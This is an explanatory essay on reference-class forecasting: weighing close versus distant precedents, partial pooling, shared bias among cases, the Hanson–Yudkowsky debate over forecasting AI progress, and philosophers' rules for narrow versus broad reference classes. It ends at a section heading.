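Forecasters often have more than two sources: their own firm's projects, other firms' projects and perhaps projects in another industry. Koby Crammer, Michael Kearns and Jennifer Wortman studied how to choose among such sources in *Learning from Multiple Sources* (2008), a machine-learning theory paper. They assume the learner can put an upper limit on how far each source differs from the target, and rank the sources from the smallest limit to the largest. They derive a bound on the error of a model trained on the first k sources. One part of the bound grows with the average difference of those sources, weighted by how much data each supplies, and another part shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The learner uses the k that gives the smallest bound.

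Weighting each class by its amount of data can make a forecast much worse, because a large, distant class can dominate the average. Suppose a firm has 10 projects of its own with no discrepancy, 100 from its competitors with a discrepancy of 1 month and 1,000 from another industry with a discrepancy of 5 months, all with σ = 6 months. The mean squared error is 3.6 if the firm uses only its own projects, 1.2 if it adds its competitors' and 21 if it also adds the other industry's.

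Statisticians now study this as transfer learning, using data from related problems to improve estimates for a target with little data of its own. Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging*, describe choosing sources by a threshold for how far a source may differ from the target. Setting it too high risks "negative transfer", where the added sources make the estimate worse. They stress that in practice nobody knows which sources fall below the threshold.

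They also point out that sources can be useful together even when none is close to the target. For example, if one class of projects ran 10 months too long and another 10 months too short, their average would have no bias. Their method searches for such combinations as well as for individually close sources. But they warn that searching for combinations can slow learning or cause negative transfer when many sources are already close.

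If the sources are very different, ordinary partial pooling reduces error only slightly. Suppose half the cases in a class have expected durations near 10 months and half near 40, with a spread of 2 months within each half. The overall τ is about 15 months, so with σ = 6 the hierarchical formula puts 86% of the weight on the target's own record, and the error falls only from 36 to 31. If the forecaster knows which half the target belongs to and pools within it, τ is 2 and the error falls to 3.6.

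Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for firms that must make thousands of similar decisions from little data, such as a clothing company that launches 6,000 items a day. Grouping the problems before pooling helps when the groups are far apart, even though finding the groups uses up some of the data, but it can't beat ordinary pooling when the groups coincide. Between these extremes, sorting is error-prone. If the two halves in the example had means only 6 months apart, a forecaster who sorted projects by their own recorded durations would put about a third of them in the wrong half.

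In *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) find a similar tradeoff in a method for choosing treatments using several hospitals' records. Pooling hospitals within groups improves their upper bound on the error by enlarging the sample, but adds a term for the differences within each group. The analyst has to specify the groups beforehand, which again requires judging which hospitals are similar.

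*Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a target with a few close sources and a few distant ones. Averaging all the sources and then shrinking the target's estimate towards that average works badly, because the distant sources pull the average away from the target and the method then borrows little from any source, including the close ones. The paper's alternative adds one source at a time, starting with the most promising, and recalculates after each step. In simulations where the sources differed in precision, it reduced the error by up to 48% compared with the strongest competing method. On real data, it was 22.1% better than the strongest competitor and 37.6% better than using the target's data alone. The proof that it finds the right sources requires a clear separation between close and distant ones,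 so sources at a middling distance remain difficult.

Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026) tested the three options directly in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, using sales from several hundred stores of a European clothing chain to estimate how customers choose between products. One version of the model used only each store's own data, another pooled all the stores, and a third shrank each store's estimate towards a pooled estimate from the other stores. Bekci and colleagues ranked the products by the revenue each version predicted, then checked how much of the actual revenue in later data came from the top-ranked products.

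Shrinkage captured 2.6 percentage points more revenue than the store-only version and 3.1 more than full pooling. The store-only version thus did slightly better than full pooling despite its noise. Shrinkage beat each alternative in more than 80% of the combinations of store, week and product category. In line with the hierarchical formula, the best amount of borrowing falls as a store gathers more data or as the stores become less alike. With several hundred stores, the chain could learn how much stores differ, but a forecaster with five precedents can't learn how much cases differ nearly as well.

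### Analogies in private equity and film

Most business forecasters have no such data and rely on cases they remember. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested in two studies which kinds of analogy, and how many, lead to better decisions. The first study concerned private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. A reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies that the decision maker already knew.

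McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Investors at one firm first forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path step by step and noting the milestones it had to meet, which produced a median forecast of about 50%. They then filled in a table that compared the investment with categories of similar ones, giving each category's average return and the investment's relative quality. Their initial median forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which retells the research from a popular book, gives different figures. It reports that investors forecast returns 50% higher on their own deals than on comparable outside deals, and lowered their forecasts sharply when someone pointed out the gap.

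Neither retelling reports what the investments earned, so the figures show that the investors were inconsistent and probably optimistic, but not how much more accurate the reference class was. The original study's comparison also differs from one between close and distant cases. Familiar analogies are deals an investor happens to remember, perhaps because they went spectacularly well, and they need not resemble the new deal. An estimate from a few familiar cases can therefore have both high variance and a large bias. The finding is a good argument against relying on memory, but a weaker one against relying on two precedents chosen for their similarity.

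The second study introduced similarity-based forecasting, which gives closer cases more weight, as the study of open-source software did, but keeps the whole reference class. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, define the basic calculation, in which each weight is the case's similarity to the target. With similarity scores sᵢ, the forecast is

(s₁Y₁ + … + sₙYₙ)/(s₁ + … + sₙ)

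Suppose a reference class has 40 films, of which 10 have a score of 1 and no discrepancy, and 30 have a score of 0.2 and a discrepancy D. Weighting the films by score instead of equally reduces the bias of the average from 0.75D to 0.375D. It raises the variance from 0.025σ² to 0.044σ², which is still less than half the variance from averaging only the 10 closest films. As with partial pooling, the result lies between using the close cases alone and counting all the cases equally.

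Lovallo described the film study in an interview for McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*. The researchers built a reference class of 40 films by genre, actors and story line. Ordinary filmgoers looked at a poster and a description of one or two lines, then rated how similar the new film was to those in the class. The researchers added these ratings to a regression that already used standard predictors, such as the budget and whether the film was an action movie. The average error in forecasts of US box-office revenue was 25%. Lovallo and colleagues report that the new method produced better forecasts than regression models.

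Lovallo took the results to the head of a film studio, who said the studio's forecasts were off by 100% on average. The studio usually based a forecast on one earlier film and had never used more than two. The studio head declined Lovallo's offer to forecast the next slate of films, saying he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

The contrast between 25% and 100% is less informative than it looks. The studio head was giving a rough impression, and his example, a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million, is an error of 50% of the forecast rather than 100%. The comparison with regression is more reliable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. The raters added new information, because people looking at a poster notice things that budget and genre leave out, and this may explain more of the improvement than the way the researchers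 combined the past films.

A different procedure also got good results from similarity ratings. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46% of the time.

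Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, recommend multiple analogies especially to managers who don't understand what causes success in their situation. For example, they suggest that McDonald's, in deciding how to respond to public concern about obesity, study the gambling, tobacco, firearms, soft-drink and baked-goods industries. A wide search makes sense when a manager can't explain success and so has little basis for relying on one case, but the same ignorance makes it hard to rate how similar each case is. Whether tobacco deserves more weight than baked goods depends on whether lawsuits or changing tastes will matter more to McDonald's, and the manager doesn't know which will.

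### Estimating the weight from a handful of cases

Partial pooling lets a forecaster combine a few close precedents with many distant ones instead of choosing between them, and this usually reduces the error. But the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each group, because the right weights depend on b or τ, and a handful of cases contains little information about either.

The gap between the close estimate and the broad one, X − Y, gives some information about b. Averaged over reruns, (X − Y)² equals V + v + b², which is also the denominator of the best weight. The forecaster could therefore replace that denominator with the observed squared gap and give the broad class a weight of V/(X − Y)², capped at the precision weight V/(V + v). This is the single-quantity version of the rule from which Jing and colleagues start. They caution that minimising an estimate of the error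 doesn't necessarily minimise the error itself.

In the project example the difference is large. If the noise is normal, the rule has a mean squared error of about 22, compared with 36 for the close project, 17 for the broad class and 13.25 for a plain average of the two. A single gap with a standard deviation of 6 months is too noisy to set the weight. Jing and colleagues designed their method for estimates made up of many numbers, such as the coefficients of a regression, where there are many gaps to combine.

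Estimating τ from a few cases is no easier. Suppose a forecaster has one record for each of five projects, the true τ is 4 months, and σ is known to be 6 months. The usual method subtracts σ² = 36 from the variance of the five records to estimate τ². About two times in five, that variance will be below 36, so the estimate of τ will be zero and the forecaster will give the target's own record no weight, when the correct weight is 31%. With twenty projects, this still happens about one time in six.

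Even with 18 baseball players, the weight is very uncertain. Efron and Morris's method kept 21% of each player's distance from the mean, but the usual method of subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance would have kept only 11%. A standard 95% range for τ runs from zero to about 8 percentage points, which allows any weight up to 60%. The forecasts succeeded because moderate errors in the weight add little to the forecast error, as in the table for the project example, and because the result was averaged over 18 players.

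A forecaster can look for evidence about τ outside the immediate class, such as how much members of other classes differed from their class averages. That gives more cases, but someone has to decide which other classes are comparable, which is another judgment about similarity. Alternatively, the forecaster can state a range for the likely bias, b, and see how much the forecast changes across it. The choice of b matters more when the close project is further from the class average. If the class averaged 36 months and the close project took 30, raising b from 2 to 6 months lowers the combined forecast from 35.3 to 33.0 months. If the close project took 12 months, the same change lowers the forecast from 33.1 to 23.8 months.

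In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo advises teams to agree on their reference cases before they see the result, because otherwise they may adjust the class until they like the answer. It makes sense to fix the weights in advance too. A forecaster who sees that the close project took 12 months and the class 36 can get almost any figure in between by choosing b, and five past cases will rarely rule that choice out.

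## When all the precedents differ from the target in the same way

No choice of weights removes a bias that all the precedents share. To see how much this matters, split each precedent's discrepancy into two parts:

dᵢ = c + uᵢ

The *shared difference*, c, is the part that all the precedents have in common. The individual part, uᵢ, varies from case to case, averages zero, and has a standard deviation of τ, the between-case spread. Suppose a publisher wants to forecast how long its first digital textbook will take and has records only of printed ones. Some of those had more chapters or slower authors than others, and these differences go into uᵢ. But printing added time to all of them and won't add any to the new one, so c is positive.

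The error of an average of n precedents is c plus the average of their individual parts plus the average of their noise. If each imagined rerun draws new precedents as well as new luck, the last two shrink as n grows and c stays where it is:

mean squared error = c² + (τ² + σ²)/n

With τ = 4 months, σ = 6 and c = 5, the mean squared error is 77 for one precedent, 35.4 for five, 27.6 for twenty and 25.05 for a thousand. Going from twenty books to a thousand barely reduces the error, because the shared difference accounts for 25 of the 27.6.

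### How many cases a large class is worth

A forecaster seldom knows c. Suppose it is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of γ (gamma). The errors that any two precedents make as forecasts of the target are then correlated, because both contain the same c. Their correlation is

ρ = γ²/(γ² + τ² + σ²)

Write s² for the variance of a single precedent's error, which is the denominator of that fraction. The average of n such errors has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas m unrelated errors would average to a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of cases*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

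n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 5 cases count as | 20 cases count as | 1,000 cases count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However many precedents there are, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. For the textbooks, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a γ of about 4.7 months, which is hardly more than the ordinary spread between one book and another. Even a modest shared difference can therefore make a thousand cases worth little more than three independent ones.

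As with any bias, the forecaster can't estimate γ or ρ from the scatter among the precedents. To estimate γ, she needs earlier targets whose outcomes are now known. She forecasts each one from the class available at the time and checks whether the misses are larger than τ and σ can explain.

A few precedents that differ from the target in unrelated ways can therefore be more useful than many that all differ in the same way. With γ at 4.7 months, no number of printed textbooks can bring the mean squared error below about 22. Four projects from different fields, whose differences from the target are unrelated but of the same typical size, bring it down to about 19. Even if those differences were typically twice as large, seven projects would give a lower error than any number of printed textbooks.

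The same caution applies to combining forecasts from several classes. A commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggested letting every plausible class shift the odds and then discounting for the correlation between classes. Two classes that each favour an outcome by three to one together favour it by nine to one if they are unrelated, but only by three to one if the second contains the same information as the first.

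Choosing precedents from different fields helps only with differences that vary between the fields. Steam, electricity and the computer have little in common as technologies, but any feature they share that the target lacks remains in c.

### Correcting for a known difference

A forecaster who can estimate c can subtract it. Suppose the new textbook will have twelve chapters, while the five most similar past books averaged nine chapters and 30 months. If, across all the past books, each extra chapter added 1.5 months, the corrected forecast is 30 + 3 × 1.5 = 34.5 months. Statisticians call this regression adjustment after matching. Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens developed a version for studies that compare people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't. They showed that when researchers match on several continuous features, the remaining differences can cause a bias that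 shrinks too slowly to ignore, even in large samples.

The correction adds variance because the forecaster has to estimate the slope from the same noisy cases. Take an average of all n past books, corrected with a straight line, and let the target lie z standard deviations from the average book on the feature in question. If s² now stands for the variance of the outcomes around the line, the variance of the corrected forecast is

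(s²/n)(1 + z²)

With the correction, the variance from estimation doubles when the target is one standard deviation from the average, and is 5 times as large at two and 26 times as large at five. Without the correction, the forecast has a squared bias of β²z², where β is the change in outcome for each standard deviation of the feature and z is the target's distance from the average in standard deviations. Correcting replaces this squared bias with an added variance of s²z²/n, so it reduces the expected squared error whenever β is larger than s/√n. For twenty books with s² = 52, that threshold is 1.6 months. Because z cancels out of the comparison, the correction looks like a good idea however unusual the target is.

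That conclusion depends on the relation staying linear. If a slight bend added half a month times z², a target five standard deviations out would be about 12 months off the line. With twenty books whose features followed a normal distribution, the publisher could estimate the size of the bend only with a standard error of about 1.1 months, and so would have almost no chance of noticing it. A wrong assumption about the relation's shape causes limited error within the range of past cases, where more data will reveal it, but a forecast outside that range depends mostly on the assumption.

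When a feature was the same in every past case, comparing those cases can't show its effect. A publisher whose books all went to a printer can't learn the effect of skipping the printer by comparing them. But it can look up how long printing took and subtract that, because a book's schedule is a sum of stages, each of which the publisher understands. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* makes the same point about engineers, who could calculate how a Moon rocket would behave before anyone had flown one because they knew how each part behaved.

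### The dispute over AI

People thinking at human speed developed all past technologies. AI that does research would be the first exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, have argued since at least 2005 about what we can learn about it from past cases. They use two terms from psychology. An *outside view* is a forecast from a reference class, and an *inside view* is a forecast from the details of the case at hand.

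Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that no such data exist for the arrival of AI. He developed the argument in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) by examining the experiments that made the outside view famous. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

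Yudkowsky accepts these results, but he thinks they hold because the new essay differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other. In the notation above, this means c is at most about τ, the typical distance between a member of a class and the class average. For AI, he thinks c is far larger than τ. The experiments aren't evidence against this view, because none of them tested a target with c far larger than τ.

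Hanson had made such a forecast in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), which lists four past occasions when a faster mode of growth appeared: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another transition was perhaps overdue, and that after it the economy would double every week to a month. Yudkowsky's 2010 post gives the doubling times as 34 million years for the size of animal brains, 230,000 years for the population of hunters, 860 years for farmers and about 15 years for the present economy. Growth therefore sped up by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57.

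With only three factors, the chance error is large even if c is zero. If their logarithms are draws from one normal distribution, the central estimate for the next doubling time is about six weeks, and the 95% range runs from about a day to more than five years. Yudkowsky was right to complain, in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that such forecasts are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. A wider range would address that complaint, which is about variance, but his main objection is about c.

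#### Why Yudkowsky thinks the shared difference is large

The report compares the problem to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a stable tradeoff between unemployment and inflation while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the tradeoff shifted. No amount of data from before the change could have revealed the new relation.

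Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended the trend past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why the old rate should still hold once minds that powerful were designing the chips. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, then engineers who run on computers should take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and reach infinite speed after 36 months. Yudkowsky thinks this calculation shows which way the old trend would be wrong, though he doesn't believe it as a forecast.

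Yudkowsky made the same criticism of Hanson, who expected the next growth mode to come from "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. An economy of ems would have vastly more workers, but of a familiar kind. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and better-designed minds would matter more than additional ones, so he considered Hanson's estimates "predictably biased way down". Hanson replied to a draft that every model has to omit important factors, and that omitting them didn't mean he thought them negligible. This is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't address the claim that the omitted factors all bias the estimates in the same direction.

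Yudkowsky claims to know the sign of c without knowing its size. He calls this approach the "weak inside view" in a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). When the process behind a trend changes, a forecaster using this approach reasons about causes but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. Yudkowsky will say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

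If c follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation γ, and the forecaster learns that it is positive, its expected value becomes 0.8γ. Subtracting that amount reduces the expected squared error from the shared difference by almost two thirds. But she needs a value for γ to do this, and subtracting more than 1.6γ makes the expected squared error larger than it would be with no correction. So the weak inside view can improve a numerical forecast only if someone supplies that value, which Yudkowsky declines to do.

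The sign can also be disputed. One reader of *The Weak Inside View*, the original posting of that chapter, pointed out that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation needs more of this help just to keep the doubling time constant, because the easy improvements are gone. The same reader added that companies which had bet on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had done badly. Yudkowsky replied that he was predicting a qualitative speed-up while the reader was extending a graph, and that he didn't know how to take the argument further. The reader's first point is a good one, because it means that part of the change Yudkowsky describes is already in the data, but it doesn't show that the rest would also leave the doubling time unchanged.

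#### Why Hanson would use distant classes anyway

Replying to the 2005 post, Hanson (2005) argued that an outside view doesn't need nearly identical cases. A forecaster can analyse any set of cases with any set of recorded features, and simple linear models often beat sophisticated human judgement even though the world isn't linear. He argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

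Hanson's argument doesn't need c to be small, only that c² + (τ² + σ²)/n is smaller than the mean squared error of the detailed reasoning that would replace the precedents, which he expects to be very large. In his 2010 comments on Yudkowsky's post, he described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum and asked how well grounded the concepts on each side are. He thought concepts such as "self-improvement" had no track record. In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, he calls reliance on untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. When past cases can't supply the correction for c, theory has to, and Hanson's worry is, in effect, that an untested theory could add more error than it removes.

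Hanson is also less confident in his own series than the 2008 post suggests. When Yudkowsky asked, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would fail to continue roughly as before, which is a substantial chance of a large c. So they mostly disagree about how to handle that possibility. Hanson would keep the class and widen the forecast, while Yudkowsky would put the class aside and reason about causes.

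taw went much further than Hanson and claimed that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect. The formula gives no support to a rule that general. With a large enough c, a class of any size will lose to an inside view of any fixed accuracy.

#### Disagreement between classes

Yudkowsky treats the variety of proposed reference classes as evidence. Kurzweil compared the arrival of advanced AI to the recent history of Moore's Law, Hanson compared it to farming and industry, and taw put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky calls this game "reference class tennis" and says that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design.

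If two classes are large enough for chance error to be negligible and their averages are D apart, at least one of them has a shared difference, c, of D/2 or more. For example, if two classes of past books averaged 20 and 40 months, at least one average is 10 months or more from the target. But this doesn't show which class is wrong, and a third class could be close to the truth. Most of the classes proposed for AI are also small or loosely defined, so chance and selective choice could explain some of the gap between their averages.

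Stuart Armstrong's *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017) treats the outside view as ordinary regression on the features of past cases, which a forecaster can drop once a good causal model explains the data. He thinks Hanson's series is weak by this standard, because it has few data points, someone chose them, and each transition already has a decent explanation specific to its time and place. If nothing connects the transitions, their similar speed-ups are a coincidence and put no limit on c for the next one.

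A commenter disputed the last step, arguing that the most recent transitions may all have come from changes in how innovations spread, perhaps because denser populations allowed more division of labour. Armstrong asked whether a newly found trove of documents on the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural one, and the commenter said that a large enough trove might. Neither offered evidence that would settle whether the transitions have a common cause.

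Armstrong makes an exception for classes that measure human error, because the people making the forecasts stay much the same even when their subject changes. This exception favours a class that Hanson proposed in 2005, which consists of past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. It could show how often people who make such predictions are right. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what the data would show when he chose the class, and that nobody has a ready-made list of its members. Both problems concern the selection of cases, and a researcher could reduce them by fixing the rules for inclusion in advance.

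#### Unlike methods under one name

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "outside view". Forecasters now use it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, and even the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. The experiments on essays and shopping tested none of these. They show that c is small when a student's last three essays are used to predict the next one, but that doesn't justify trusting a hunch that strange predictions fail. Naming the method instead would be clearer, because a listener could then ask which cases the forecaster used and why.

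However, a class can deserve some weight even if it is very different from the ones in the experiments. In the late 2010s, some people argued that AI had reached the intelligence of insects just as computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive with human-level computing power. But around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared the machines of his day to insects, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had reached roughly that level in the 1970s. These systems had little in common technically, but in each case an observer had formed a loose impression of how clever a machine was, and the record of such impressions is a reason to distrust new ones. That record is thin, since some of the early remarks may have been little more than quips, and a careful comparison with real insect behaviour would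 deserve less suspicion.

The weighting formula for two estimates with unrelated errors supports this use of distant classes, because a large c reduces a class's weight without making it zero. For example, if the class has four times the mean squared error of the alternative, its best weight is one fifth.

#### What would show how large the difference is

In the 2009 discussion, taw asked for evidence that the weak inside view does better than chance. Hanson doubted it too, but said he would defer to systematic data. He proposed collecting past topics, recording which view each style of analysis favoured at the time, and scoring each style by what people now think was right. Yudkowsky had also wanted to know how well the two methods had done when they conflicted over a change in underlying causes, but found it hard to think of a historical example.

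To estimate γ from such a collection, a researcher could find past trends whose causes changed, forecast each one from the data before the change, and compare the forecast errors with the ordinary scatter. Even with ten independent examples and no other source of error, the estimate of γ² would have a standard error of about 45% of its true value. The researcher would also have to judge whether those changes were similar enough to the replacement of human researchers to count. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research avoid that judgement, because they concern the difference that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

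## Rules for choosing between a narrow and a broad class

Philosophers of probability faced the tradeoff between close and distant cases in the nineteenth century. Every person belongs to many reference classes, and the frequency of a given outcome differs from class to class. In *The Logic of Chance*, Venn considered the survival prospects of an Englishman named John Smith. Smith comes from a particular part of England and lives in a particular province of British India, and many such details bear on how long he will live. Venn still rejected the very narrow classes these details define, because probability deals with averages of large numbers and few people share all of Smith's attributes. He called this reason practical rather than theoretical.

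In the 1930s, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis, that means the records of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, if there are enough of them. His rule doesn't specify how many are enough. If 8 of 16 such patients died, the estimated death rate is 50%, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Whether that is too imprecise depends on how misleading the rate for all 21-year-olds would be, and the rule doesn't take that into account.

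Forecasters sometimes know a frequency precisely for a broad class but only imprecisely for a narrower one, a problem philosophers call the *conflict of narrowness and precision*. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann 2017) gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. In the example, 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, but the figure for those aged 32 could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Forecasters can't always ignore the narrower class. In medicine, the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often too broad to help with a particular patient.

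### Choosing between intervals

The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed rules for this situation in 2001. Two intervals conflict if each contains values that the other leaves out. When the intervals for a narrow and a broad class conflict, the forecaster uses the narrow class. When one interval lies inside the other, she uses the tighter one, whichever class it comes from. The figure of 27.3% lies inside the interval of 20% to 50% for men Roland's age, so his probability of smoking is 0.273, and the data on men his age have no effect.

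Wallmann objects that tiny changes in the data can completely change the answer. Suppose the interval for the narrow class runs from 0.2 to 0.6. If the broad frequency is 0.20, it lies just inside the interval, so the answer is exactly 0.2. If it is 0.19, it conflicts with the interval, and the answer becomes the whole interval. In another of his examples, with five nested classes, moving the lower end of one interval from 0.19 to 0.20 changes the answer from "between 0.4 and 0.8" to "between 0.21 and 0.22".

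The rules also treat every value in an interval alike, although the sample usually provides more support for values near the centre. For example, 10 successes in 25 cases give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6, but that result is about 14 times as likely if the true frequency is 0.4 as if it is 0.2. A forecaster who answers 0.2 because the broad class has that frequency ignores good evidence against that value.

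Stone's 1987 example shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A company orders that 51% of the balls in its urns be red, while its Taiwan division orders between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from an urn made in Taiwan, and you win a meal if you correctly guess whether it is red or black. Kyburg and Teng's rules give red a probability of 0.51, which favours guessing red. But red is the better guess only if the Taiwanese share is above 50%, which is a small part of the possible range, so Stone and Wallmann sensibly recommend black.

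### Why narrower classes can be more accurate

Most philosophers simply assumed that a narrower class is better when both frequencies are known. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, offers a proof. Let p be the frequency in a class, and suppose the forecaster gives every member the same probability v. The average squared error is then

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = p(1 − p) + (v − p)²

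which is smallest when v equals p. Suppose 25 of 100 patients relapse, including 6 of the 10 who are over eighty. For those ten, a forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24, while a forecast of 0.25 has one of 0.36.

Thorn proves the same result for every proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The result does not hold for some other measures, such as average absolute error. By that measure, a forecast of certain relapse for the ten older patients has a smaller error (0.40) than a forecast of 0.6 (0.48).

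The theorem also compares only policies that treat indistinguishable cases alike, and it adds up the scores over every member of a class. Most importantly, it assumes that the forecaster knows the frequencies exactly, which removes variance from the problem. If she has to estimate p from a random sample of k members, her expected squared error for a new member is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/k). Using the known frequency q of the broad class instead gives p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The narrow class is better only if

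k > p(1 − p)/(p − q)²

When the broad class has a frequency of 0.25, two cases are enough to justify using the narrow class if its frequency is 0.6. The forecaster needs 23 cases if the narrow frequency is 0.35 and more than 84 if it is 0.30. So no fixed sample size makes statistics reliable in Reichenbach's sense.

Thorn recognises that always preferring the narrower class leads to a single-member class, whose frequency is unknown but must be 0 or 1. He therefore replaces an unknown frequency with its expected value, the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. He finds the probabilities by counting.

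In Thorn's example, Company B has 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit, where either 20% or 30% are NCOs. Thorn considers every possible group of ten soldiers from the company. Groups with two NCOs are slightly more common than groups with three, so he gives 20% slightly more weight. He reports weights of 51.5% and 48.5%, and a probability of 0.2485 that Bill is an NCO. His formula yields 52.6%, 47.4% and 0.247 instead, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

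Problems arise when the possible frequencies are further apart. Wallmann calculates that if the command unit has either 20% or 70% NCOs, Thorn's method gives 0.203. Groups of ten with two NCOs outnumber groups with seven by 156 to one, so the method treats 20% as almost certain. It doesn't account for the evidence that whoever narrowed the possibilities to 20% and 70% presumably had for taking 70% seriously.

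The method gives such extreme weights because random groups from the same population are very alike. If 25% of a company of 1,000 soldiers are NCOs, about 95% of the possible groups of 100 would have between 17% and 33% NCOs. But forecasters pick classes that they expect to affect the outcome, rather than picking at random, and they are often right. Wallmann points out that smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with sex, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if these groups were random subsets of the population. A command unit isn't a random subset either, because an army chooses its members partly by rank. In partial-pooling terms, Thorn's counting assumes that narrow classes differ only by luck, with no true spread between them.

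### A prior from the classes that people use

Wallmann would base the weights on classes that people use in forecasts. He calls the distribution of frequencies among such classes a natural distribution. The forecaster uses it as a Bayesian prior and updates it with whatever data she has on the narrow class. In his example, the data are a random sample of 16 members, 8 of which have the outcome.

He gives no figures for the prior, but a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown frequency, can illustrate the method. A Beta(2, 6) prior has the same effect as 8 earlier cases with 2 successes, and a Beta(25, 75) prior the same effect as 100 earlier cases with 25 successes. Both have a mean of 0.25, the assumed frequency in the broad class.

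| Prior | Its standard deviation | Estimate after 8 successes in 16 | Estimate after 80 successes in 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 6) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Beta(25, 75) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

This is partial pooling for yes-or-no outcomes. It avoids the jump in Kyburg and Teng's rules because, for a prior of fixed strength, changing the broad frequency from 0.20 to 0.19 can't move the estimate by more than 0.01. The Beta(25, 75) prior has about the same spread as the random groups of 100 soldiers, so a forecaster who adopted Thorn's assumption for classes of 100 would learn similarly little from 16 cases.

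Wallmann also proposes, as a general principle, that data on the narrow class should get more weight than the expectation from the broad one. His Bayesian method doesn't guarantee this. The 16 cases get two thirds of the weight under the Beta(2, 6) prior but only about one seventh under the Beta(25, 75) prior. Which weight is right depends on how much the classes differ.

One of his complaints against Thorn also applies to his own method. In the Company B example, raising the higher of the two possible frequencies from 40% to 60% lowers Thorn's answer from about 0.27 to 0.22. With a Beta(2, 6) prior and no further data, the same change lowers the answer from 0.26 to 0.23. A more extreme possibility can be so much less probable that it adds less to the average, so this isn't a fault in either method. The better complaint is about the size of the weights, since the Beta(2, 6) prior favours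 20% over 70% by about 39 to one, compared with 156 to one for random groups.

Wallmann suggests finding a natural distribution by collecting a sample of forecasts that people have made from broad classes, then checking the frequencies in the narrower classes that people also used. He leaves this work to others. A forecaster would want a prior from classes like her own, and deciding which those are is another choice of reference class. The choice matters because narrow classes differ much more in some fields than in others. Age groups may differ greatly in how much they smoke, while Theising's company data suggest that industries differ little in sales growth.

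### Letting a statistical criterion choose

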